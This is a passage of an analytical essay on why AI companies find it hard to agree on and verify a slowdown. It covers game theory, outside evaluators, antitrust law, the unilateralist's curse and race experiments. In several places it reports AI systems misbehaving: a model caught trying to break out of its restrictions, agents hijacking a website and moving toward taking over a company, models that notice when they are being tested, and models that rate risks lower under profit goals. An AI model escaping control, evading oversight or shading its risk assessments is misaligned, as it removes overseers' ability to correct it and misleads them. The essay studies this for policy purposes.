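Rivals also struggle to tell safety research from work on more capable systems, because both use the same staff, chips and models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about misalignment from them. He thinks researchers can learn much more from today's models, so a company that used a pause well would run many experiments on its most capable systems. From outside its data centre, a rival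 could easily mistake those experiments for work on a successor. As long as that is true, AI research is close to the most dangerous case in Jervis's table.

### The arithmetic of keeping a deal

Game theorists often model a lasting agreement as a prisoner's dilemma that the same two players repeat. In each round, a player gets *T* (the temptation) for racing while the other holds back, *R* (the reward) if both hold back, and *P* (the punishment) if both race. *T* is larger than *R*, which is larger than *P*. The players value a payoff in the next round at *w* times the same payoff now. Each holds back until the other races, then races in every later round.

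A player that keeps the deal gets *R* in every round, worth *R*/(1 − *w*) in total. One that breaks it gets *T* once and *P* from then on, worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the deal is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

If *T* = 10, *R* = 6 and *P* = 2, the threshold is 4/8, or 0.5. At a weight of 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 60 and breaking it is worth 28, so both sides hold back.

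Now suppose the race has a 50% chance of ending in each round because someone finishes the system. The next round then happens only half the time, so the weight on its payoff falls from 0.9 to 0.45. Keeping the deal is now worth about 10.9 and breaking it about 11.6, so the deal fails even though neither side has become less patient or less worried about the danger. This calculation also leaves out the prize for finishing first, which increases the temptation to cheat if cheating makes a side more likely to win it.

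Bad news about control can save a deal that would otherwise fail. If it lowers the value of a joint race from 2 to 0, the threshold drops to 0.4 and a weight of 0.45 is enough. If it lowers *T* below 6, the game becomes a trust dilemma, in which nobody wants to cheat a partner who is holding back. But the same events can also suggest that the race is nearly over. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. One is the Hugging Face break-in, which made racing look worse. The other is the drastic acceleration of AI progress since about the summer of 2026, which left everyone fewer rounds in which to reward restraint.

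A very alarming finding can also make a deal to stop harder to enforce. The penalty for cheating is that the other side starts racing again. If one side is so frightened that it would hold back even after being betrayed, a more optimistic rival can cheat without facing that penalty.

### Catching a cheat in time

The formula assumes that each side notices cheating after one round. If discovery takes *k* rounds, the cheater collects *T* in each of those rounds, and the deal holds only if *w* to the power *k* is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). With the same payoffs and a weight of 0.9, the deal holds if discovery takes six rounds but not if it takes seven. If the race also has a 10% chance of ending in each round, the deal holds only if discovery takes three rounds or fewer.

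After both sides stop, the frontrunner can stay ahead of a laggard that cheats only if it detects the cheating in less time than its lead. Suppose the frontrunner is six months ahead and the laggard secretly resumes at its usual speed. If the frontrunner finds out after three months, it is still three months ahead and can restart, but after nine months the laggard has already passed it. The laggard has no lead to protect it if the frontrunner cheats, so it needs faster detection or stronger guarantees.

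Faster research would leave inspectors less time to catch a laggard that kept building. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If a laggard doubled its pace in the same way, it would make six months' worth of progress at the old rate in three months, and inspectors would have half as long to catch it.

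Between states, the most promising things to inspect are physical. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few firms can make, and the data centres that house them use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a scheme for checking limits on large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, developers would keep records to show inspectors how they had produced each snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

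Such a scheme could reveal a huge training run that broke a treaty, but it would reveal much less about small experiments or a new training method worked out on a whiteboard. It also wouldn't help much if better methods eventually made specialized chips unnecessary.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

AI companies have begun to let in a different kind of inspector, an outside evaluator who works in their offices. Amodei calls this the "key step" in making promises to slow down verifiable, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's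 own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can make METR remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides which information falls into them.

Such redactions limited what METR could publish about the speed of Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say where redactions mattered, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

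When a British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material because it could speed up other developers. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify. The same conflict would arise under any agreement to slow down, because the evidence that would reassure a rival could also help it catch up.

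An inspector and a company may also disagree about whether the company has reached the point at which it promised to act. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had promised its rivals to slow down at that threshold, the rivals would have needed someone to decide whether it had been crossed, and they could not have checked the redacted evidence themselves.

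OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called employee-like access a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow Anthropic, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four outside groups:

- Apollo Research is studying whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months.
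- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.
- Transluce is reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week visit.
- Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These groups can see some of what OpenAI's staff see, including source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's publishing terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally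 confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers have the same complaint. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite answer.

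Critics of the Anthropic arrangement question both METR's suitability as an inspector and the access it has been given. SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw its permission at any time. Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal authority. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' public claims about losing control are still too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to produce and publish more evidence before people rely on them to verify commitments.

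Neither company set up its programme to monitor compliance with a pause. An evaluator can certify that a company has stopped only if they know that no forbidden run is under way anywhere in the company. An evaluator who sees only an agreed set of runs can report on those runs but cannot rule out others.

### A deal the law may forbid

Unlike states, companies can sign contracts and ask a court to enforce them, but US antitrust law may prevent them from using a contract to agree on a pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most such agreements against the harms, but they usually condemn a deal between competitors to limit output without hearing any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a joint pause could count as such a deal.

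The antitrust risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop developing similar models until someone fixes the problem. The risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because there is no agreement. It is higher if each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that triggers the pauses, and highest if the companies make a formal pact with one another. The features that would make companies keep to a pause, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that they had an agreement.

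A safety defence against an antitrust claim might fail. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more lenient when the danger is an AI catastrophe, but a company's lawyers must also consider years of litigation and the threat of triple damages.

Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Both can be right, because a company can delay its own model without anyone's permission but may need legal protection to exchange binding promises with a competitor. Rivals need those promises to solve the commitment problem.

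Felstead suggests that US regulators could publish guidance on when a joint pause would be judged by weighing its benefits against its harms. This would reassure companies but would not bind courts or private plaintiffs. He would prefer a statute that requires developers to stop at specified danger levels, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. However, he considers this the least likely solution in the near term, and an American statute would still leave open what China would do.

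### Smaller steps and speed limits

One reply to the commitment problem is for each side to take a small step, wait for the other to match it, and then take a slightly larger one. A side that is betrayed loses only one step, and each matched step gives it some reason to trust the other. Anthropic's invitation to METR worked roughly like this, since OpenAI followed within about a month, though on narrower terms. But a rival that keeps small promises may still break a large one, and the last step before superintelligence could be worth more than all the earlier ones together.

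Another reply is to limit speed instead of demanding a halt. According to ABC News, Amodei thinks the most feasible international agreement would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. Joint testing before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves would be harder still. He argues that slowing progress from extremely fast to somewhat fast would sacrifice "relatively little strategic advantage" and could greatly improve safety. He compares such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other.

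The repeated game offers a test of this argument. Suppose a half-measure brings half the benefit of full restraint and half the temptation to cheat. With the earlier numbers, each side gets 4 instead of 6 if both comply, 6 instead of 10 if it alone cheats, and still 2 if both race. The threshold is (6 − 4)/(6 − 2), which is 0.5 again. Betraying a half-measure therefore does less harm, but the promise is no easier to keep.

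Amodei's proposal does better only if the benefits and the temptation shrink by different amounts. If the half-measure brings most of the safety, so that both sides observing it is worth 5, the threshold falls to 0.25 and a weight of 0.45 is enough. The argument therefore depends on his claim that slowing down a little adds a lot of safety, which is most plausible if haste is the main danger.

A speed limit also helps by making the race last longer. If the limit cuts the chance that the race ends in any given round from 50% to 25%, a weight of 0.9 falls only to 0.675, which is above even the original threshold.

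The main weakness of a cap on the speed of AI progress is that it is hard to verify. Inspectors may be able to establish whether a banned training run took place, but they can only estimate speed. After 11 weeks of privileged access to Anthropic, which cooperated, METR estimated the company's pace at about twice the old rate. Brinsa reports that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. If a treaty had capped progress at 1.5 times the old rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic had broken it.

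## Would competitors believe the finding?

Rivals would have no reason to stop unless they believed the evidence, even if they could check each other's promises. They are less likely to believe it in a race, because the people judging whether AI can be controlled stand to gain or lose by the answer. Honest disagreement can be enough to keep the race going even when nobody is swayed by self-interest.

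### The most optimistic developer sets the pace

Suppose five companies have built similar systems that are too dangerous to develop further. Each company studies its own system separately and has an 80% chance of concluding that it should stop. The chance that all five reach that conclusion and stop is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%, so about two times out of three at least one company goes ahead. With ten companies, the chance that all of them stop falls to about 11%. For five companies to have a 90% chance of all stopping, each would have to judge correctly about 98% of the time.

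Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. In their model, everyone wants what is best for the group, and people's errors are random, as likely to be pessimistic as optimistic. A race adds a private reward for going ahead, so the problem is probably worse among AI companies.

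Something like the five-company example happened in September 2026. Within nine hours, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI endorsed slower development, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who is more optimistic about AI, resisted a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

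If the five companies pool their separate estimates and all act on the average, the chance that all five stop rises from 33% to about 97%, assuming that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A binding majority vote would raise it to 94%. But if all five rely on the same report, and that report has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that they stop is only 80%, because they are all right or all wrong together. Pooling works best when each company contributes its own evidence, which companies can't do if they keep their test results secret.

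Bostrom and colleagues warn that people often disagree even after seeing the same facts. They suggest that anyone about to act alone should first ask why nobody else has. In one version of their model with four decision-makers, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the benefit is at least one standard deviation (the typical size of an error) above break-even. An AI company, however, has a reason to become less cautious when others stop, because the prize is then easiest to win.

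The lone dissenter is sometimes right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without wide consent, and Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice to conform could imply that Galileo should have stopped investigating and promoting the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. But Galileo's critics could correct their mistake later, while a company that wrongly went ahead with an uncontrollable superintelligence might not be able to.

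### Warnings from interested parties

A company that warns of danger may gain if others listen. It can help write the resulting rules, and if everyone pauses at once, a company that is ahead keeps its lead.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, made that charge on the day Amodei called for slower development. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the warnings were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop" (quoted in Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*). Regulatory capture means that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

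Sacks also accused the companies of wanting an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and questioned METR's independence, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. His suspicion extended to the outside evaluator and the departing employee, both of whom a doubter might otherwise have consulted.

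Some critics on the left share part of this distrust. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

A pause could serve the companies in other ways. *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, which EconoTimes republished from The Conversation, argues that a pause might prevent stricter laws, such as the ban on superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could hold back smaller competitors, especially Chinese ones. A pause would also let overstretched companies concentrate on profit, and give them a respectable excuse if their progress was already stalling. That last suggestion fits poorly with METR's estimate a month later that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The point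 about chips is harder to answer, because a Chinese official who hears an American company warn about AI and ask for tighter export controls in the same essay has an obvious reason to doubt the warning.

Such a motive makes a warning weaker evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. A company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it were not, because a pause would be useful to it either way. The warning should then raise the listener's estimate only to 27%. If the company also backed its warning with a large sacrifice, one it would still make 90% of the time if the danger were real but only 10% of the time if it were not, the estimate should rise to 69%.

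OpenAI's postponed share listing may be one such sacrifice. Berkowitz reports that Altman ended hopes of a huge share sale by saying the company had too much safety work to do to go public in 2026. But companies postpone listings for many reasons, and OpenAI gave up none of its lead by waiting. Slowing its research while competitors continued would be a much more convincing signal.

Sacks was therefore right that stopping unconditionally would show sincerity, but wrong to treat a refusal as proof of bad faith. In the earlier example with a 15% risk, a company that thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a safe win is good will keep to a joint slowdown but will not stop alone. Its call for one would be sincere, but it would look the same as the cynical company Sacks describes.

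Some people do believe AI developers' warnings. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll in which 60% of American voters thought that AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Musk, a fierce competitor who had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown, answered Amodei's essay with "Dario is right." Rivals with similar models can check a warning against what they see in their own laboratories, whereas officials mostly have to decide whom to trust.

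### A fault to repair

A developer can accept that an incident happened and still see no reason to stop. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued this in a 2024 essay on whether a developer would withdraw an AI it caught trying to escape. He imagines a company whose models already do most of its research, where staff catch a model making a determined attempt to break out of its restrictions.

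Such an attempt settles the matter for people who already feared one. Their colleagues can answer that models often do strange things, that this one may have been imitating stories about rogue AI, and that one episode is weak evidence of its general goals. They can also point out that the model is extremely valuable and that a rival is close behind. Shlegeris doubts that the worried side would win that argument, even with such dramatic evidence.

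The colleagues' answer is defensible, because many faults are isolated. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that the behaviour is deep-rooted, and expects deep-rooted behaviour to return after a repair 80% of the time and an isolated fault to return 20% of the time. One recurrence should raise its estimate from 10% to 31%, a second to 64% and a third to 88%. A sensible company could therefore patch and continue after the first escape attempt, but not after several failed repairs. However, it can get this evidence only by continuing, with a more capable model each time.

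A repair can also seem to work when it hasn't. Hashim and colleagues quote a September warning from Dan Selsam, who works on model capabilities at OpenAI, that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so developers are losing the ability to see how they behave unobserved. If Selsam is right, a company has less reason than it used to for believing that a problem is fixed when it doesn't recur in testing.

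Written promises to stop also leave room to treat the danger as something to fix. OpenAI's safety framework commits it to "halt further development" if a model reaches a critical level of capability. One sign of that level is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI said its models had exploited one such flaw in the Hugging Face attack, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, thought the attack seemed to meet the definition. A company could reply that exploiting one flaw doesn't meet a definition that requires many. Even if the clause applied, OpenAI would have to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards.

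At least one piece of evidence counts against Shlegeris's pessimism. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. However, OpenAI did not give up building such models.

### Evidence that threatens a plan

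People may also misjudge a finding through what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence in a way that favours the conclusion they want while feeling objective. A leader who knowingly accepts a 15% risk might change course if the stakes rose, but one who has convinced himself that the risk is only 2% would see little reason to reconsider.

*Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) studies managers who competed repeatedly in a tournament with large rewards for doing well. Each time, they learned how they had performed relative to the others, yet they still predicted that they would do better than they did. They also remembered their past results as better than they were, and the managers with the rosier memories tended to make the more overconfident predictions. This is discouraging if a series of bad test results is supposed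 to slow the AI race.

Companies have the same difficulty with products they have already backed. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) reviews research in which managers interpreted later bad news in light of their early optimism, and persisted with failing products even as they got better information about them. The paper attributes this more to sunk investment and office politics than to ignorance, and concludes that better data will not help much while those incentives remain.

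Public officials can also be biased in how they interpret evidence. *Biased Policy Professionals*, by Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, reports experiments with staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid department. Ideology affected how these officials interpreted evidence, despite their explicit mission to be impartial. The experiments also tested for sunk-cost bias, which On Think Tanks describes as keeping a project open after spending enough on it, even when the evidence shows it won't work. Elected politicians may be even harder to persuade. Research described in *Biased by Design?* found that they misread policy information that challenged their views, and resisted attempts to correct the bias more than the public did.

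Having an AI system assess the finding may not remove the problem. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) gave language models the same evidence of danger under different business instructions. Models with a profit goal identified the same risks but rated the situation as less severe, even when the instructions warned that missing a real risk would be costly. A company that asked its own models to review a negative finding could therefore get a reassuring answer that reflected its instructions.

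Discussion seems to help. In a follow-up with a small group of British aid staff, the World Bank found that talking a question over in pairs improved accuracy by 12% in the test of confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and eliminated the sunk-cost bias, but made no real difference to how officials responded to the framing of a choice. None of these experiments involved a danger to the participants' own lives, and fear might make people more careful. But the aid officials also had no rival who would benefit while they stopped to talk.

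### Reasons not to look, or not to tell

A company that publishes a negative finding risks lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, while rivals that stay quiet do not. Suppose disclosure would do the company 10 units of harm and exposure of a cover-up would do 40. Concealment then has the lower expected harm to the company if the chance of exposure is below 25%. Never running the test is better still for the company, since it then has nothing to hide. EconoTimes gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, causing many deaths.

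In 2026, however, both OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of incidents involving their own models, and lawsuits and official inquiries followed. This counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which nobody discloses such incidents. But the victim of the Hugging Face break-in could have gone public itself, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping it secret. EconoTimes also cites a September Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in a previously undisclosed breakout. Published incidents are a poor guide to how often companies stay silent, and worrying results that never left the laboratory are the hardest for outsiders to learn about.

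A race makes it hard to get everyone to stop, but the unilateralist's curse can also make a finding hard to keep secret. If five companies find the same flaw and each independently has a 20% chance of publishing it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Inside a company, one employee can be enough to disclose it. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably disapproved.

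### What is hard to explain away

A finding is most convincing to a rival who can reproduce it. If Meta's engineers saw the same loss of control in Meta's models, they could no longer dismiss it as OpenAI's fault or Anthropic's lobbying. Replication is weaker evidence if every company runs the same flawed test, so the most useful replications use different models and different methods.

An outside investigator can establish facts that a company has reason to play down. According to Platformer, METR's investigation of the July attack found that AI agents had already taken a step towards taking over an AI company. But Sacks's doubts about METR show that an evaluator who satisfies one side may not satisfy another. Rivals would more readily accept a team they had helped choose, just as arms inspectors are more credible when some come from other countries than the one being inspected.

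Visible harm is easier to interpret than a test score, and people don't have to trust a company's account of its motives to see that a third party's servers have been attacked. A small disaster can warn people about a larger one, but they might lose control of a superintelligence without first having a smaller disaster that they could survive.

Agreement among competitors is also hard to attribute to one company's interests. When staff from several AI companies signed a joint statement in July, Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that a consensus across "many bitter rivalries" deserved attention. Still, an industry can share an interest in favorable rules, and people give up little by signing a statement. An admission is stronger evidence when the speaker loses by making it and asks for nothing in return. By that measure, Altman's statement that OpenAI had interrupted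 its own training was better evidence of alarm than any appeal for a joint slowdown.

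## How do people in experiments respond to risk when they are racing?

Competitors who accept that a danger is real may still not slow down. Researchers can test this by paying people to compete in a simple game and telling them the exact risk, so that doubt about the danger doesn't affect their choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026 by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, describes the experiment closest to the AI race. Players were not measurably more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although Fernández Domingos and Han had expected them to be.

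### A race with a known risk

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited people online and paired them as rival companies in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more within each round. A player who chose it alone got 2.4 units and left the rival with 0.6, while two Unsafe players got 2 each and two Safe players got 1 each. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players could not know in advance which round would be last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

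Each Unsafe choice also raised the risk of a setback that would wipe out everything the player had earned in the race. That risk was the share of the player's choices that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. Someone who chose Unsafe half the time in the 60% version faced a 30% risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer the setback.

The table shows what fixed strategies would earn on average, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on:

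| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

When the risk is 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does, and two players who both choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who both choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, a player limited to these two strategies faces a trust dilemma. Raising the risk from 60% to 90% removes most of what two players earn when both choose Unsafe, but people chose Unsafe just as often.

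Players could also change course during the race. At 90% risk, the best response to a reckless rival is to lose narrowly, by choosing Safe once and then copying the rival. A player who does this finishes half a step behind, collects the payment for each round and never faces the setback. Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. When selection for success was strong, the model predicted that Unsafe play would fall almost to zero at 90% risk. The researchers had to add a lot of randomness to match what people did.

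### What the players reacted to

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. One was that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%. The other was that people's general appetite for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, would predict how they raced. The data supported neither prediction. The results about what did influence players come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after seeing this, so those results need to be repeated with new participants.

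In those analyses, which cover 2,888 decisions by 338 people, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. In the fullest regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent played Unsafe as after the opponent played Safe (a log-odds coefficient of about 0.6). A player who would choose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move would therefore choose it about 65% of the time after an Unsafe one.

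The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe fell by about a quarter for each step they were ahead. That result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first moves (*p* = 0.11). Players who had just chosen Unsafe showed no such caution when ahead.

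Even the effect of the opponent's move shrinks in the preregistered statistical model, which allows each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. The coefficient there is 0.28, an odds ratio of about 1.3, and just misses statistical significance. Some of the similarity between partners may therefore have another cause. But players in many other repeated games also copy their opponents, which makes the result more believable.

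The level of risk may have mattered at the lower end of the range. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version later, and in a simple comparison people chose Unsafe significantly more often in it than in the other two. The difference is not significant in the regressions, which account for partners' influence on each other. The mix of players also differed between versions, with South Africans making up 69% in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version. So the experiment gives some reason to think that people distinguish a low risk from a high one, but no reason to think that they distinguish a high risk from a very high one. It tested no risks between 10% and 60%, a range that includes the 15% used in one of the theoretical models of when a state should stop.

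### Language models in the same race

AI systems responded to risk quite differently from people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the two-player race. Newer versions have since replaced some of these models. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

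The level of risk affected several models' choices much more than it affected people's. Gemini 3 Flash chose Unsafe every time when the maximum risk was 10%, but 54% of the time when it was 90%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at low risk and almost never at high risk. GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time, close to the human average, but its choices depended much less on its opponent's last move than people's did.

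Instructions mattered even more. When Pham and colleagues assigned models a personality, the models played Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often under the most daring description than under the most cautious one. People's measured appetite for risk, by contrast, had almost no relation to how they played. If a company asked a language model whether to stop, the answer would therefore depend heavily on the model and prompt it chose, and might be a poor guide to what its directors would do.

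It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old model that was not among the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but calculated expected earnings correctly only 17% of the time. Stronger models may do better, but a plausible series of moves is not enough to show that they understood the game.

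### Who suffers when the race goes wrong

The main limit of the race experiment is that only players who won or tied risked the setback, so a player could avoid the danger entirely by holding back. Losing control of a superintelligence would be a catastrophe for everyone, including a competitor that had stopped racing on its own.

The experiment's design could bias the results in either direction. People raced even though holding back would have protected them completely, so they might race more when it protects them less. But the Unsafe players risked only their own money, and they might have been more careful if a setback had also ruined the other player. The two players also could not talk to each other, and they had little reason to want each other to hold back, except that it made winning easier.

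Economists have studied shared losses in a different kind of game, which imitates climate negotiations. A group loses money unless its members' contributions together reach a threshold. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg reported in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012) that fear of crossing a dangerous threshold can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game much like the trust dilemma. Players still cooperated when they did not know exactly how bad the loss would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was.

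Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then measured how much of that uncertainty groups can face and still cooperate. They put 500 German students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1 for the group, and every chip paid each member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. When the threshold was 150 chips, a fair share was ten cheap chips and five expensive ones, for €6. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

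The average threshold was always 150, but in four of the five versions the students knew only a range, and a computerised wheel picked the number afterwards:

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 with certainty; the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
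| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None with certainty; one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Theory had predicted a sharp change between the second and third rows. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer, so the net cost is €0.95. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range *W* chips wide, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/*W*. The chip is worth buying if 15/*W* is more than 0.95, so *W* must be below about 15.8. When the range is 10 chips wide, the extra chip saves its buyer €1.50 on average. When it is 20 chips wide, the chip saves only €0.75, so the buyer does better to leave the purchase to others.

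### Vague and precise findings about AI

A developer deciding whether to build a slightly more capable model faces a similar calculation. Suppose it learns that people will lose control of AI at some point in the next 100 equal steps of capability, and that each step is equally likely to be the one where this happens. The next step then carries a 1% risk. If the evidence narrows the range to the next ten steps, that risk rises to 10%. A race that never stops ends in disaster either way, but the wider range makes each further step look almost harmless.

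On this reasoning, a theorem that no one can control every possible superintelligence would do little to slow anyone down, because it does not identify the model at which control fails. A repeatable result showing that models with a certain ability escape their safeguards would do more. Finding out at what point the catastrophe would begin may help more than finding out how bad it would be. Ajeya Cotra's complaint about companies' vague public claims therefore matters for cooperation as well as for inspection.

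A serious objection to applying the 2014 result so directly is that the dividing line depends on the size of the loss. If failure had cost each student €150 instead of €15, the line would have moved from 15.8 chips to 158, and the theory would have predicted cooperation even with the range from 100 to 200. A bad enough catastrophe might therefore justify restraint even on vague evidence. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the loss at €15 throughout, so their experiment did not test whether people would respond that way.

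Even past the dividing line, where vagueness should have led a purely self-interested player to buy no chips, the groups still bought some. In the widest range, most students gave either nothing or ten chips, the number available at the lower price. If AI companies behaved similarly, a vague warning might lead them to take inexpensive precautions, such as more testing, but not to make the larger sacrifice of giving up a lead.

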